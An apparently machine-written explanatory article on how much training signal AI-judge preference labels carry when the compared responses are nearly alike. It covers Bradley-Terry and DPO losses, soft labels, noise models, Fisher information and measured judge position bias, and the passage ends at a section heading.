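# How much signal AI-generated preference labels carry when the responses compared are nearly alike

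## How an AI judge's comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on preferences that come from an AI system instead of from people. The model being trained, called the policy, writes two responses to a prompt. A language model acting as judge picks the better one, and training makes responses like it more probable. The policy and the judge may be the same model. A large part of RLAIF's appeal is its lower cost. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimates that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

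The two responses in a comparison usually come from the same model answering the same prompt, so they are often similar in quality. The judge still picks one as better, and the pair goes into the training data with the rest. How much a model can learn from such a label depends on how the rest of the pipeline uses it.

### From comparisons to a score

RLAIF takes most of its method from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long, and asked which clip they preferred. They trained a neural network to predict those choices, and trained the agent to raise the network's predicted score. Later work on language models used the same design with text instead of clips.

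The unit of data is the preference pair: a prompt $x$ with two responses, one marked chosen ($y_w$, the winner) and one marked rejected ($y_l$, the loser). To get from pairs to scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score $r$ and makes the probability that one response wins a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

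$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response's chance is about 95% when the scores differ by 3, about 73% when they differ by 1, and only 52.5% when they differ by 0.1. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

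*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the Bradley-Terry formula can also represent a noisy or unreliable labeller. Such a labeller will almost never choose the worse response when the score difference is large, but will choose it 47.5% of the time when the difference is 0.1. These errors are label noise, which falls in both directions and averages out over enough labels. The basic formula has no term for judge bias, a consistent preference for, say, the first response or the longer one, which does not average out however many labels are collected. The formula also lets the error rate fall to zero as the score difference grows. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this of real people, so they assumed a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random.

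The scores themselves come from a reward model. This is typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for each response. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs. Only differences between scores enter this loss, so adding the same constant to both responses changes nothing.

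In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts the policy towards higher scores. A penalty, weighted by a constant $\beta$, keeps the policy close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the version from before this stage. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards kinds of text that the reward model scores inaccurately, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

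Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that "maximize the reward, minus the penalty" has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward, which gives $\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term in $Z(x)$. That last term depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy $\pi_\theta$ itself. Give each response a score for how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference model does:

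$$s_\theta(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The DPO loss is then the reward model's loss with $s_\theta$ in place of $r$:

$$-\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

Each step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger push on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and steadier training among the method's advantages. The loss takes only a winner and a loser, so it ignores how sure the judge was, which is a problem for close pairs. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so $s_\theta$ is zero for every response and every pair gets the same weight, whether the judge was certain or nearly split.

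### The labelling step in Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced RLAIF, kept track of how sure the judge was. The goal was to train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, using no human labels for harm. People supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, and a language model supplied all 182,831 for harmlessness, one for each prompt. Most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke a harmful answer.

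The policy, which has already had some fine-tuning on its own revised answers, produces two responses to the same prompt. A separate judge, in most runs a plain pretrained model, then compares them. Its prompt begins with a few worked examples, followed by the conversation, a principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". One principle is to choose the less harmful response, the one "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The researchers read off the probabilities the judge assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next piece of text and rescale them to sum to one.

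The result is a soft label, for instance 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. A hard label would round this to 1 and 0. With a soft label $q$ for response A, and $p$ for the reward model's own probability that A wins, the loss becomes

$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $p$ equals $q$. A soft label of 0.5 therefore teaches the reward model to give both responses the same score, while a hard label drives the scores apart however thin the judge's margin was. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. They suspected that this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that the option it rates at 70% really is the better one about 70% of the time. They checked calibration on a test set of comparisons, each with a known better answer, and that is a kinder setting than two fresh samples from one model.

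When Bai and colleagues let the judge reason in writing before answering, the reasoning usually ended by naming an option. The probabilities that followed were therefore close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on them gave more extreme responses. They then clamped the probabilities, first to between 20% and 80%, which helped slightly, and then to between 40% and 60%, which helped more and which they kept for their main results. In Bradley-Terry terms, a label of 0.99 corresponds to a score difference of about 4.6, and a label of 0.6 to one of about 0.4, so clamping limits the damage from an overconfident mistake. But if nearly every raw label is near 0 or 1, nearly every clamped label is 0.4 or 0.6, and the labels don't distinguish obvious cases from toss-ups.

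Lee and colleagues built a second version at Google with the PaLM 2 models. Their judge chose between "1" and "2". They ran every pair twice, reversing the order of the responses, and averaged the two results because they had found that order affects the judge's choice, especially with smaller judges. They too trained the reward model on soft labels such as 0.6 and 0.4. But to measure how often the judge agreed with people, they rounded to hard labels, so a 0.51 counted as much as a 0.99. Human raters also had difficulty with close pairs. In the harmlessness task, so many responses were equally safe that ranking them was difficult, so the raters rated each response on its own instead of comparing two side by side.

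Raters in the 2017 system could call two clips equally good, in which case the label was split evenly, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the pair was dropped. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a study of reward learning in robotics from the labels of vision-language models, mentions that labellers may have a similar option, "no discernible preference". The A/B question in Constitutional AI has no third answer, so a tie can appear only as a probability near one half, and only if the judge is unbiased and nobody rounds the label.

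### A pair with no winner

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), which proposes generating the two responses from contrasting prompts, includes an example of what can go wrong. A user who has been asking how to ruin someone's reputation wants to make an ugly accusation against them. The first response suggests simply stating it in a tweet, and the second advises against the specific word and recommends a vaguer accusation, so both help the user smear the person. The judge, LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, gave the first response 0.422 and the second 0.577.

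Yang and colleagues place that margin at the 60th percentile of label polarity (how far the label leans to one side) in the RLAIF data they generated with LLaMA-7B. Roughly six pairs in ten therefore had a label closer to an even split.

Used as a soft label, 0.577 trains the reward model to score the vaguer accusation about 0.31 above the tweet. The push on the score difference is the label minus the model's current prediction, so it is 0.077 for a reward model that starts at 50%. Rounding the label to 1 raises the push to 0.5, more than six times as strong, in favour of a response that is no better. However, when Yang and colleagues trained a reward model on LLaMA-7B's soft labels, it ended up with very weak preferences of any kind, so they also tried a version with hard labels.

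If the 0.077 were pure noise, other pairs would cancel it, but it may include a systematic bias. Yang and colleagues print five randomly selected harmlessness pairs scored by LLaMA-7B, including this one, and in all five the second response has the higher probability. They remark that the model may lean towards whichever response comes second. Five pairs are very weak evidence, but if the judge's probability for option (B) is a few percentage points too high regardless of content, then part of the 0.577, perhaps most of it, reflects the order of the responses.

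In another run in the same appendix, the larger LLaMA-30B both wrote and scored responses to the same conversation, and this time the responses differed. One asks the user how they want to go about it, and the other advises against it if the accusation is untrue. The judge gave 0.514 to the first and 0.485 to the second, a near tie that slightly favors the worse response. A label close to one half therefore doesn't prove that the responses were equally good, because sometimes the judge has missed the difference.

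LLaMA-7B was a weak judge even by 2023 standards, and Yang and colleagues gave it no worked examples, while Bai and colleagues gave theirs several. Measurement would have to show how much of the gap a better judge closes. A better judge would have helped with the LLaMA-30B pair, but with the tweet and the vaguer smear it could at best have reported a tie.

### Two meanings of "nearly alike"

People who write about this problem tend to say that the two responses are "too similar", and the phrase covers two different things. The quality gap is the true difference between the responses on whatever the training is meant to improve, such as harmlessness or accuracy. The surface distance is how much they differ in wording, length and style. Either can be small while the other is large. Suppose a user asks whether to clean the bathroom with a mixture of bleach and vinegar. These invented pairs cover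 the four cases:

| Quality gap | Surface distance | One response | The other response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | "Never mix them. They give off chlorine gas." | "Don't mix them. They release chlorine gas." |
| Small | Large | "Never mix them. They give off chlorine gas." | "Pick one, and rinse the tiles well before you use the other, because the two together produce toxic fumes." |
| Large | Small | "Mixing them is unsafe." | "Mixing them is safe." |
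| Large | Large | "Never mix them. They give off chlorine gas." | "Sure, plenty of people do, and your tiles will sparkle!" |

Label accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response really is the better one, means little for the first two pairs, because neither pair contains a better response. In "Never" against "Don't", the responses differ in little except position, so a biased judge has few other features to favour. The rinsing pair is riskier because the advice is more than twice as long as the bare warning. A judge biased towards length will pick the advice, and will pick the longer response in similar pairs, so the reward model will learn that longer is better. The reputation example carries a similar risk, because the tweet and the vaguer accusation have few words in common but do much the same harm.

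Two responses can have nearly identical wording but opposite meanings, as when one says "safe" and the other says "unsafe". A correct label on this pair is very useful because those two letters are the only difference the reward model can learn from. A filter that discards pairs with overlapping wording would remove this one as a duplicate. A pair that contrasts a warning with a cheerful go-ahead is easier to judge, but the responses differ in tone and punctuation as well as in safety, and the reward model cannot determine from one label which of those differences mattered.

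Yang and colleagues object that in ordinary RLAIF, two responses sampled from the same prompt often differ little or not at all in quality on the attribute that matters. They instead generate the two responses from separate prompts that ask for opposite qualities. They keep the wording of the prompts as close as they can (in one illustration only "harmless" and "harmful" differ), so that the responses differ widely on that attribute but are otherwise similar.

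## What theory says about the information in a close comparison

Yang and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical model that is simple enough to solve by hand and quantifies the claim that close pairs get poor labels.

### A judge that sees quality through noise

In the model, the quality of a response is a single number. Quality across responses to one prompt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s_G$. The judge sees the quality of each response plus an error, and picks whichever response looks better. The two errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $s_D$.

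A label is wrong when the errors are large enough to reverse the true order. A standard result about normal variables gives the share of correct labels:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{s_G}{s_D}\right)$$

Yang and colleagues set both spreads to 1 and report the answer for that case, 0.75. The general formula is not in their paper but follows from their assumptions. Only the ratio of the two spreads matters:

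| Judge's error compared with the spread in quality ($s_D/s_G$) | Label accuracy |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 85% |
| Equal | 75% |
| Twice as large | 65% |
| Five times as large | 56% |

It matters that both responses come from the same model and prompt, because a policy that answers a question in much the same way every time has a small $s_G$, which puts even a fairly precise judge in the lower rows. Every label accuracy that Yang and colleagues measured in practice was below 75%, which they take as a sign that the judge's error is substantial.

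The 75% is an average over easy and hard pairs. If the true gap between two responses is $d$, the judge is right with probability $\Phi(|d|/\sqrt{2}s_D)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s_D = 1$, this probability is 92% at a gap of 2, 76% at a gap of 1 and 56% at a gap of 0.2. Yang and colleagues simulated a hundred million pairs, and the judge correctly labelled 52.8% of those with a gap of at most 0.2.

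It would be easy to conclude that these very close pairs are the whole problem, but the model doesn't support that. They make up about 11% of all pairs and account for about a fifth of the wrong labels. Throwing them all away would raise accuracy only from 75% to 78%. More than half of the errors fall on pairs with gaps between 0.2 and 1, where the judge is right about two times in three. (Yang and colleagues do not give these shares, but they follow directly from the model.)

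The assumption of independent errors is doubtful for responses with nearly the same wording. A judge that overrates one will probably overrate the other for the same reason, and the shared error cancels in the comparison. A correlation of 0.75 between the two errors would have the same effect as halving $s_D$ and would raise accuracy to 85%. The model accounts for the quality gap but not for how similar the wording is, so it is probably too pessimistic about a pair like "Mixing them is safe" and "Mixing them is unsafe", and less so about two equally good answers in different styles.

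Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, reach similar numbers with a different model of the labeller. Quality is again normally distributed, but the labeller is right with probability $\sigma(\beta|d|)$, the Bradley-Terry curve with a skill parameter $\beta$. Accuracy is about 67.5% when $\beta s_G$ is 1 and reaches 84.3% when $\beta s_G$ is about 3.2. Because accuracy depends only on this product, doubling the spread of quality between responses improves the labels exactly as much as doubling the labeller's skill.

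They also prove that, for a broad family of bell-shaped quality distributions, labels are more accurate on average when the responses compared answer different prompts, because average quality varies from prompt to prompt and widens the quality gaps between responses. Some of that added accuracy may be of little use, since a policy doesn't choose its questions and gains nothing from learning that answers to easy questions are better than answers to hard ones.

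### Labelling by prompt in the same model

Contrastive prompting changes the model in two ways. The two responses now come from prompts with different average quality, a distance $\Delta\mu$ apart, and the label simply marks the response from the positive prompt as chosen. No judge is involved, so $s_D$ drops out:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta\mu}{\sqrt{2}\,s_G}\right)$$

With $\Delta\mu = 0$, the label is a coin flip. With $s_G = 1$, a distance of about 0.95 matches the judge's 75%, and a distance of 3 gives about 98%. Both figures come from the formula, which Yang and colleagues do not print.

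At a distance of 3, they again selected the pairs whose true gap was at most 0.2, and labelling by prompt was right on 57.4% of them, against the judge's 52.8%. Labelling by prompt can beat chance on these pairs even though it ignores what the responses say. When the two averages are far apart, a near tie requires an unusually bad response to the positive prompt, an unusually good response to the negative one, or some of both. The responses must depart slightly further from their averages for the positive one to fall just behind than for it to stay just ahead, so it is ahead slightly more often.

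When the true gap has size $|d|$, labelling by prompt is right with probability $\sigma(\Delta\mu\,|d|/s_G^2)$, so it behaves like a Bradley-Terry labeller that becomes more accurate as the prompts move apart. With both spreads at 1, it beats the judge on the closest pairs once $\Delta\mu$ exceeds about 1.13. But 57.4% accuracy is still poor, and most of the gain comes from having fewer close pairs. When $\Delta\mu$ is 3, close pairs make up about 1% of the data instead of 11%.

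Yang and colleagues aim for a moderate contrast between the prompts, because pushing them as far apart as possible would make the labels nearly perfect but the examples trivially easy. They expect larger models to have smaller spreads in both quality and judging error, and suggest weaker contrasts for such models. They had not tried this, and used the same prompts for LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B.

### How much a noisy label is worth

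When accuracy falls from 75% to 52.8%, labels lose much more information than the percentages suggest. Suppose each label scores +1 if it picks the better response and −1 if it picks the worse. If labels have accuracy $a$, the average score is $2a-1$, while the random scatter of a single score stays close to 1. Averaging $n$ labels shrinks the scatter to about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the number of labels needed to keep the average a given multiple of the scatter grows in proportion to $1/(2a-1)^2$. The information in each label is therefore roughly proportional to $(2a-1)^2$.

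*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a result of the same form for preference training. If noise flips each label with probability $\varepsilon$, its method needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. Setting $\varepsilon = 1-a$ gives each noisy pair roughly the same weight as before, $(2a-1)^2$ of a clean pair.

For Yang's judge, the weight is 0.25 at 75% accuracy and about 0.003 at 52.8%, so one average label is worth about 80 labels on very close pairs. This ratio is calculated from the two accuracies, and neither paper gives it. On close pairs, labels assigned by prompt are 57.4% accurate. Each is worth about seven of the judge's labels on such pairs, but one average label is still worth about eleven labels assigned by prompt. These ratios are rough because they treat every label as a vote on the same question.

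Random noise of this kind is expensive but curable. Chowdhury and colleagues correct the DPO loss by subtracting the part that flipped labels contribute on average. Write $L(y_w,y_l)$ for the ordinary loss on a pair and $L(y_l,y_w)$ for the loss with the labels swapped. The corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

and its average over the noise equals the loss on clean labels. They tested it by training GPT-2 large, an older and fairly small model, to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, after flipping 40% of the labels at random. The formula puts the cost of that much noise at a factor of 25. After 1,000 steps ordinary DPO had a mean reward of 0.88, and the corrected version had 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data.

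That success doesn't transfer directly to close pairs. Before adding the noise, Chowdhury and colleagues removed every pair whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less, so they flipped labels only on pairs with a clear winner. They also used the same flip rate for every pair, and the theory assumes that this rate is known. A real judge is wrong more often when the gap is smaller, and its error rate isn't given in advance. The correction also divides by $1-2\varepsilon$, which goes to zero as the label approaches a coin flip.

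*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss that uses a separate flip probability for each pair, meaning the probability that the pair's label is reversed. A pair's weight falls to zero when that probability reaches 0.5, and above 0.5 training can favor the response that the label rejected. Zero weight is the right treatment for a tie, if the flip probability is estimated well.

Calibrated soft labels have a similar effect without any added mechanism. When a reward model scores both responses equally, a label of 0.75 produces a gradient about nine times as large as a label of 0.528 does.

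Another common approach is to filter out wrong labels by discarding the examples with the highest loss, on the theory that mislabelled examples are harder to fit. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *ROPO* that random flips at a rate $\eta$ multiply the distance between DPO's learned preference probabilities and one half by $1-2\eta$. With 30% flips, a true preference of 90% becomes 66%. The preferred response still ranks first, but the margin between correct and flipped labels shrinks. In their worked example, with 30% flips and true preferences of 60%, the model's predictions must be within 4 percentage points of their final values before the loss reliably separates correct labels from flipped ones. With true preferences of 52.8%, the limit by the same formula is about 1 point. Filtering by loss therefore works worst on close pairs, where the labels are least reliable.

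### Do uncertain pairs teach the most?

Under the Bradley-Terry model, very close pairs can be uninformative even with no judging error beyond the model's own randomness. This answers a serious objection from active learning, the branch of machine learning that studies which examples are worth labeling. One of its oldest rules is to pick the examples where the model's predictions are least certain, because a label adds nothing if the model can already predict which response will win. By that rule, pairs where each response has a nearly 50% chance of winning should be the most valuable. Yang and colleagues grant that classifiers usually benefit from examples near the boundary, but reply that this holds only if someone can label them accurately. That reply is fair, but the Bradley-Terry one is stronger because it doesn't depend on additional judging errors.

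The relevant quantity is Fisher information, which measures how precisely data pin down an unknown parameter. Suppose that the reward depends on one feature of the response, with unknown weight $w$, and that the two responses differ by $x$ on that feature. The score difference is $wx$, the first response wins with probability $p = \sigma(wx)$, and one label carries this much information about $w$:

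$$I = p(1-p)\,x^2$$

The first factor is largest at $p = 0.5$, and the old rule looks only at this factor. But $x^2$ goes to zero as the responses become alike, and it falls much faster than $p(1-p)$ rises. Setting $w = 1$ gives the following values, again by direct calculation:

| Gap $x$ | How often the better response wins | Information, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 2% |
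| 1 | 73% | 45% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 100% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 38% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 5% |

A label is most informative when the gap is about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. A pair with a gap of 0.2 carries about 1/44 as much information. Pairs with very wide gaps are also less informative, because the better response almost always wins whether the weight is large or moderate. Only upsets would distinguish the two weights, and upsets almost never happen. Random flips make this worse because they look the same as upsets. If noise flips one label in ten, the most informative gap falls to about 1.8.

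The best gap depends on the weights $w$, which one is trying to learn. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) notes that optimal designs for these comparisons are therefore only locally optimal, and that comparing an item with an identical one gives no information. In practice, one has to guess the weights, choose pairs, and update the guess.

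Sun and colleagues warn against wide gaps for a different reason. Their bound on the error in an estimated reward difference has $p(1-p)$ in the denominator, so it becomes very large for lopsided pairs, and they advise comparing responses that are relatively close in reward. The bound concerns the exact size of the difference, though, and the same paper argues that a reward model often needs only the right order. The advice to spread responses out can therefore still hold, since a pair with a 98% accurate label is good evidence about order, even though it is poor evidence about size.

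The objection is stronger when the responses differ on several features instead of the one assumed so far. The score difference is then a weighted sum of the feature differences, and it can be zero even when the individual differences are large. For example, if one response is much more accurate, the other is much kinder, and their scores tie, each label is a coin flip, but a series of such labels reveals how much accuracy is worth a given amount of kindness. The information is still $p(1-p)$ times the squared feature differences, now in matrix form, and both factors are large here. Labels on two near-duplicates would also split 50–50, but they would reveal almost nothing because the feature differences are tiny.

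A rule that looks only at the predicted probability can't tell these two cases apart. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a measure that can, and *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) writes it out for pairwise comparisons, with $z$ for the label and $w$ for the weights:

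$$H[z] - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H[z \mid w]\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin. The formula subtracts the uncertainty about the label that would remain if the weights were known from the uncertainty about it now. When two responses are near-duplicates, the label is a coin flip whether or not the weights are known, so the result is 1 − 1 = 0. When one response is more accurate and the other is kinder, the label may be a coin flip only because the weights are unknown. Learning them would settle it, so the result is close to 1. Houlsby and colleagues found that methods that don't account for inherent uncertainty, including plain maximum entropy, did poorly on an artificial dataset with a noisy region.

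Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested these ideas on reward models for language. Their preferred rule chooses the batch of pairs that maximizes the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, a classical criterion called D-optimality. It favours pairs that differ in many directions and whose outcomes are neither ties nor nearly certain. Shen and colleagues compared this rule with seven other strategies, using responses from three open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and prompts from two datasets, one on harmlessness and one on helpfulness. In each round, they used a strategy to choose between 125 and 1,000 pairs to label, then retrained the reward model. They scored the model on how well it ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and on how good its top choice was.

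D-optimality and a variant that takes earlier labels into account did best and were the most stable. Choosing the pairs with predicted preferences closest to 50% and choosing those with the largest predicted difference both did worse. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the 50% rule picked pairs much as random sampling would. When Shen and colleagues allowed comparisons across prompts, the 50% rule improved more than any other strategy. A plausible explanation from the theory is that responses to different prompts can tie on score and still have very different content.

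These results answer the objection only for a good labeller. An existing reward model supplied the labels and also served as the standard of truth, so the labels had no systematic errors by that standard. The selection rule also depends on having features that capture what matters, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. The formula for information assumes that the Bradley-Terry model correctly describes the labeller. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, advises treating the model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process. An AI judge with systematic biases departs from the model.

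### A lean that more labels do not remove

Let $d$ be the true score difference between the first and second response. For an unbiased Bradley-Terry judge, the first wins with probability $\sigma(d)$. Now give the judge a fixed lean $b$ towards the first response:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma(d + b)$$

With $b = 0.4$, the judge picks the first of two equal responses 60% of the time. When $d = 3$, this lean only raises the probability of picking the first response from 95% to 97%. But when the first response is worse by less than 0.4, the judge still picks it more than half the time.

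Suppose that it is worse by 0.2. The judge then picks it 55% of the time. Asking again makes things worse. If the answers were independent, the majority of 101 votes would be wrong 84% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 votes would be wrong about 99.9% of the time. In general, a score difference estimated from $n$ labels on such a pair has an expected squared error of about

$$b^2 + \frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}$$

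where $p$ is the probability that the judge picks the first response. The second term shrinks as labels accumulate, and the first does not.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) uses this distinction to contrast people with AI judges. It models human feedback as the true reward plus random noise, and AI feedback as the true reward plus a systematic bias, such as a preference for wordy or confident answers. A policy trained on AI feedback maximizes both the true reward and the bias, because the feedback doesn't separate them. This contrast is too simple, since people also have consistent preferences for irrelevant features and AI judges also make random errors. But the point about optimization holds for any labeller with a systematic bias. The bias affects a comparison through how much more it favours one response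 than the other. As the quality gap between the responses shrinks towards zero, that difference can remain just as large, and it then decides the label.

The effect of a lean depends on what the judge leans toward. If it leans toward a position, showing the responses in random order makes the lean favour each response equally often. A tie is then a fair coin flip again, and the lean becomes ordinary noise, which still weakens the signal. For close pairs, a lean of 0.4 removes only about 4% of the signal, but a lean of 3 removes about 80%, because the judge then picks the same position almost regardless of content.

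A judge biased towards length favours the longer response whichever order the two are shown in. Suppose the true reward gives length a weight $w$ and the judge adds a bias $c$ per unit of length. The labels are then exactly those of an unbiased judge whose reward gives length a weight of $w + c$, and a reward model will learn that weight. Choosing pairs with high Fisher information only lets it learn that weight from fewer labels. The bias has the most influence on the label in the pairs that looked most promising earlier, those with equal quality but very different features.

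The methods for noisy labels don't help much here. The corrected DPO loss assumes that flips are random and less common than correct labels. When the judge has a lean, its errors are concentrated on particular pairs, and on some of them the wrong label is more likely than the right one. A loss with a flip probability for each pair could handle this in principle, but it would need evidence about the errors other than the judge's own confidence, which is affected by the same lean.

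Label accuracy below 50% can hint that something other than noise is affecting the labels. In the Gaussian model, accuracy never drops below 50%, however large $s_D$ is, and position bias doesn't push it below 50% either if the order is random. LLaMA-7B's harmlessness labels agreed with a reward model trained on human preferences only 44% of the time. Either the judge favoured some feature more common in the more harmful responses, or the reward model was measuring something other than harmlessness. The theory can't be used to determine which explanation is right, or to find the size of $b$ or the ratio $s_G/s_D$ for any real judge.

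Labelling by prompt removes the judge's bias but can introduce another. In the model, the two prompts change only the average quality of the responses. If the positive prompt also tends to produce longer answers, the labels will also favour length, even if they are 98% accurate on quality.

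## How reliable AI judges are on close pairs, and what better labelling can recover

Lee and colleagues took some early measurements of real judges, using three sizes of PaLM 2. They had each judge compare pairs of Reddit post summaries and counted how often its choice matched a human annotator's. They also swapped the order of the two summaries and recorded how often the judge chose the same position again.

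| Judge | Agreement with people | Same position chosen in both orders | Position favoured in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (large) | 78.0% | 18% | First, 94% of the time |
| PaLM 2 S (small) | 73.8% | 21% | Second, 91% of the time |
| PaLM 2 XS (extra small) | 62.7% | 56% | Second, 99% of the time |

If a judge goes by content, it should pick the other position when the two summaries are swapped. The smallest judge instead picked the second position both times on 55% of all pairs. The large and small models favour opposite positions, so a correction tuned on one could make the other worse.

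The 78% agreement is for clearer summary pairs, not close ones, because Lee and colleagues first dropped every pair on which the human annotator had not been highly confident. The two summaries also often came from different models, which probably widened the gap in quality between them. Lee and colleagues did not filter their two dialogue tasks by confidence, and the best agreement there was 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness, though the difference in tasks may explain some of the drop. They also cite an estimate that people agree with each other on 73–77% of the summary pairs, but that estimate is for the dataset rather than its clearer cases, so comparing it with the 78% favours the judge.

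Better prompting helped a little. On summaries, the largest judge's agreement was 76.1% with a bare question, 77.5% when it was asked to write out its reasoning first, 77.4% with detailed instructions like those given to human raters, and 78.0% with both. Two worked examples raised agreement on harmlessness from 69.4% to 72.1% but slightly lowered it on the other tasks, and eight examples with the detailed instructions cut summary agreement to 69.8%. With three to four thousand pairs per task, each figure has a sampling error of roughly 0.7 points, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. The choice of model mattered far more, with agreement rising about 15 points from the smallest to the largest.

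Lee and colleagues had the judge write several rationales with some randomness and averaged the resulting preferences. This consistently lowered agreement, even though averaging should remove noise. A likely reason is that the judge usually wrote a single rationale without randomness, always choosing the most probable next piece of text. Random sampling can produce worse arguments, and averaging the preferences they lead to may not be better than relying on one good argument.

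Even the 62.7% judge's labels were good enough to train on. People preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the labels came from the largest judge, a difference that was not statistically significant. A reward model trained on the small judge's labels matched held-out human preferences 66.4% of the time, slightly more often than the judge itself, as one would expect if many of the judge's errors were noise. But these labels also came from pairs in which the two summaries were often written by different models, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when nearly every pair is close.

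### Newer judges and contested pairs

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared three much newer judges with people on 27,734 response pairs, excluding questions with an objectively correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 agreed with people on 70.0% of pairs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 68.0% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 70.5%. These rates are lower than PaLM 2 L's 78%, but the pairs are harder, so the drop doesn't show whether judges have improved.

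Position bias also persists. The order was random, so an unbiased judge would choose the second response about half the time. GPT-5.1 chose it 53.1% of the time, Gemini 52.1% and Claude 61.2%. If every pair were a tie, the biased-judge formula would put Claude's lean at about 0.46. Its true lean is presumably larger, because many pairs have a clear winner that Claude would choose in either order.

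*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) is the broadest measurement. It compared verdicts from 21 judges on 50,013 pairs with reference labels from people, AI systems and benchmarks. In the Qwen3.5 family, agreement with the reference rises from 48% at 0.8 billion parameters to 71% at 27 billion, but slips to 69% at 122 and 397 billion. The best judge, Kimi K3, reaches 72.7% with 2.8 trillion parameters. Beyond about 30 billion parameters, using a larger judge therefore improves agreement very little on these pairs. Each judge gave its overall verdict with the responses shown in only one order, so position bias lowers all of these figures somewhat.

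Cao and colleagues call a pair contested if at least a third of the judges who chose a winner chose the less popular response. Two judges agree on 74.0% of all pairs but only 49.8% of contested ones. The second figure follows almost entirely from the definition, because when 21 judges choose a winner and split 14 to 7 or closer, the rate at which two of them agree must fall between 48% and 53%. It is more informative that 23% of pairs are contested.

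Judges split on many pairs that are not near-duplicates. In one, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful. They disagreed about which quality mattered more, as in the earlier case where one response is more accurate and the other is kinder. Across the collection, when two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of comparisons of single attributes such as clarity or level of detail.

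The 85.9% covers only comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer in both orders. When two judges chose different winners, only 22% of the comparisons met that condition. If "no stable answer" is counted as an answer, judges agree less on attributes than on overall winners, after allowing for chance. Agreement also fell to 64.2% for factual accuracy and 66.0% for the correctness of the final answer, two attributes where a judge's reliability matters most.

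### Fifty verdicts on the same pair

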